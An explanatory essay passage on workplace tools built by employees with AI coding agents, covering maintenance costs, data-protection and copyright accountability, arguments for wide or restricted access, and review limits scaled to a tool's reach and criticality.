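Maintenance time grows with the number of tools. If employees have built 300 small tools that are still in use, and each needs two hours of repairs a year, the repairs take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. If the builders have left and a colleague needs another day to understand each tool, the total rises to about 3,000 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. A current coding agent would reduce that total a lot because it can explain unfamiliar code quickly, but it can't always work out why the builder wanted a rule, such as leaving refunded orders out of a total.

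Figures on upkeep are scarce. Appian's *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) presents a survey of UK technology leaders about isolated applications, which it calls "aloneware". Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026) reports that 79% said they spend at least a tenth of their innovation budget on developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing such applications. That spending includes building the applications, so the figure doesn't isolate upkeep. Appian also sells a platform meant to replace them.

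**Responsibility for errors.** Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must report a leak of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can't report a leak well if it doesn't know about the tool involved. Leslie Kanthan, who runs a company that optimises code, argues in Computer Weekly's *Rise of the citizen developer* that someone without a coding background will struggle to show regulators exactly what an application does with sensitive data. Weber adds in a footnote that AI-written code may infringe other people's copyright, which would also become the employer's problem. Techstrong's *Hello My Name Is … and I Am an AI Builder* (2026) lists ownership, review and accountability among the questions that no tool resolves.

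### Wide access or restricted access

Supporters of wide access argue that the person with the problem understands it best. The marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec quotes David Peterson's 2020 claim that when such a person can also build the solution, the result is "magical and utterly unique". Anthropic's data partly support this view, since knowledge of the task was associated with success. Weber cites research that employees who build their own tools feel more motivated and autonomous.

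Without a homemade application, workers often have no application at all. Before they had Retool, 52% of its builders relied on spreadsheets or manual workarounds, and about a quarter said that problems went unsolved because developers had too much other work. These figures come from customers' recollections in a sales document, but developer backlogs are a familiar complaint. A spreadsheet that only one person understands has many of the same weaknesses as a vibe-coded tool. Banning vibe coding may also move the work to private accounts that the employer can't see.

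The argument for restricting what untrained people build with AI is that they can't judge the result. In Computer Weekly, Kjell Carlsson of the software company Domino Data Lab says a user needs a lot of understanding to know "what good looks like". Hans de Visser of Mendix, which sells a low-code platform, would keep beginners inside a "walled garden" such as Microsoft's Power Apps, where they can build simple forms and approval reminders on top of company data. Both were talking about an earlier generation of models, and Carlsson's view that these tools suit only routine tasks is out of date. But even with better models, it is still an open question who checks the result and who is responsible for it.

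Zapier, Retool, Appian and Mendix all recommend guardrails, but they also sell platforms that supply them, so their agreement is weak evidence that a company needs to buy one. People with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions, though. Louisville's city government looks for interested employees in each department and gives them tools and training, while a central office and the security team set the limits, according to its chief AI officer in Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The article doesn't report how many of the resulting tools are in use. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, told Fortune (2026) that agents could reach billions of people if OpenAI managed to "sandbox it properly".

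At OpenAI, Codex's share of AI output in jobs such as legal and recruiting rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, and then to 75% within a month, during a company-wide push with training sessions. The tool was improving at the same time, usage was unlimited, and the employees work for the company that makes it. Growth is likely to be slower at other employers, but the speed of the change suggests that how easy a workplace makes it to use the tool can matter more than people's stated willingness.

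Much of the disagreement is about where to set limits on these tools. De Visser suggests judging a tool by how many people it reaches and how critical it is, and Ong and colleagues propose three tiers for clinics that work in much the same way. This seems better than deciding which employees may build tools, because the harm from an error depends mainly on the data and people it affects. By that test, a payroll tool needs a second person to review it even if a professional wrote it, while a lunch rota made by a beginner does not.
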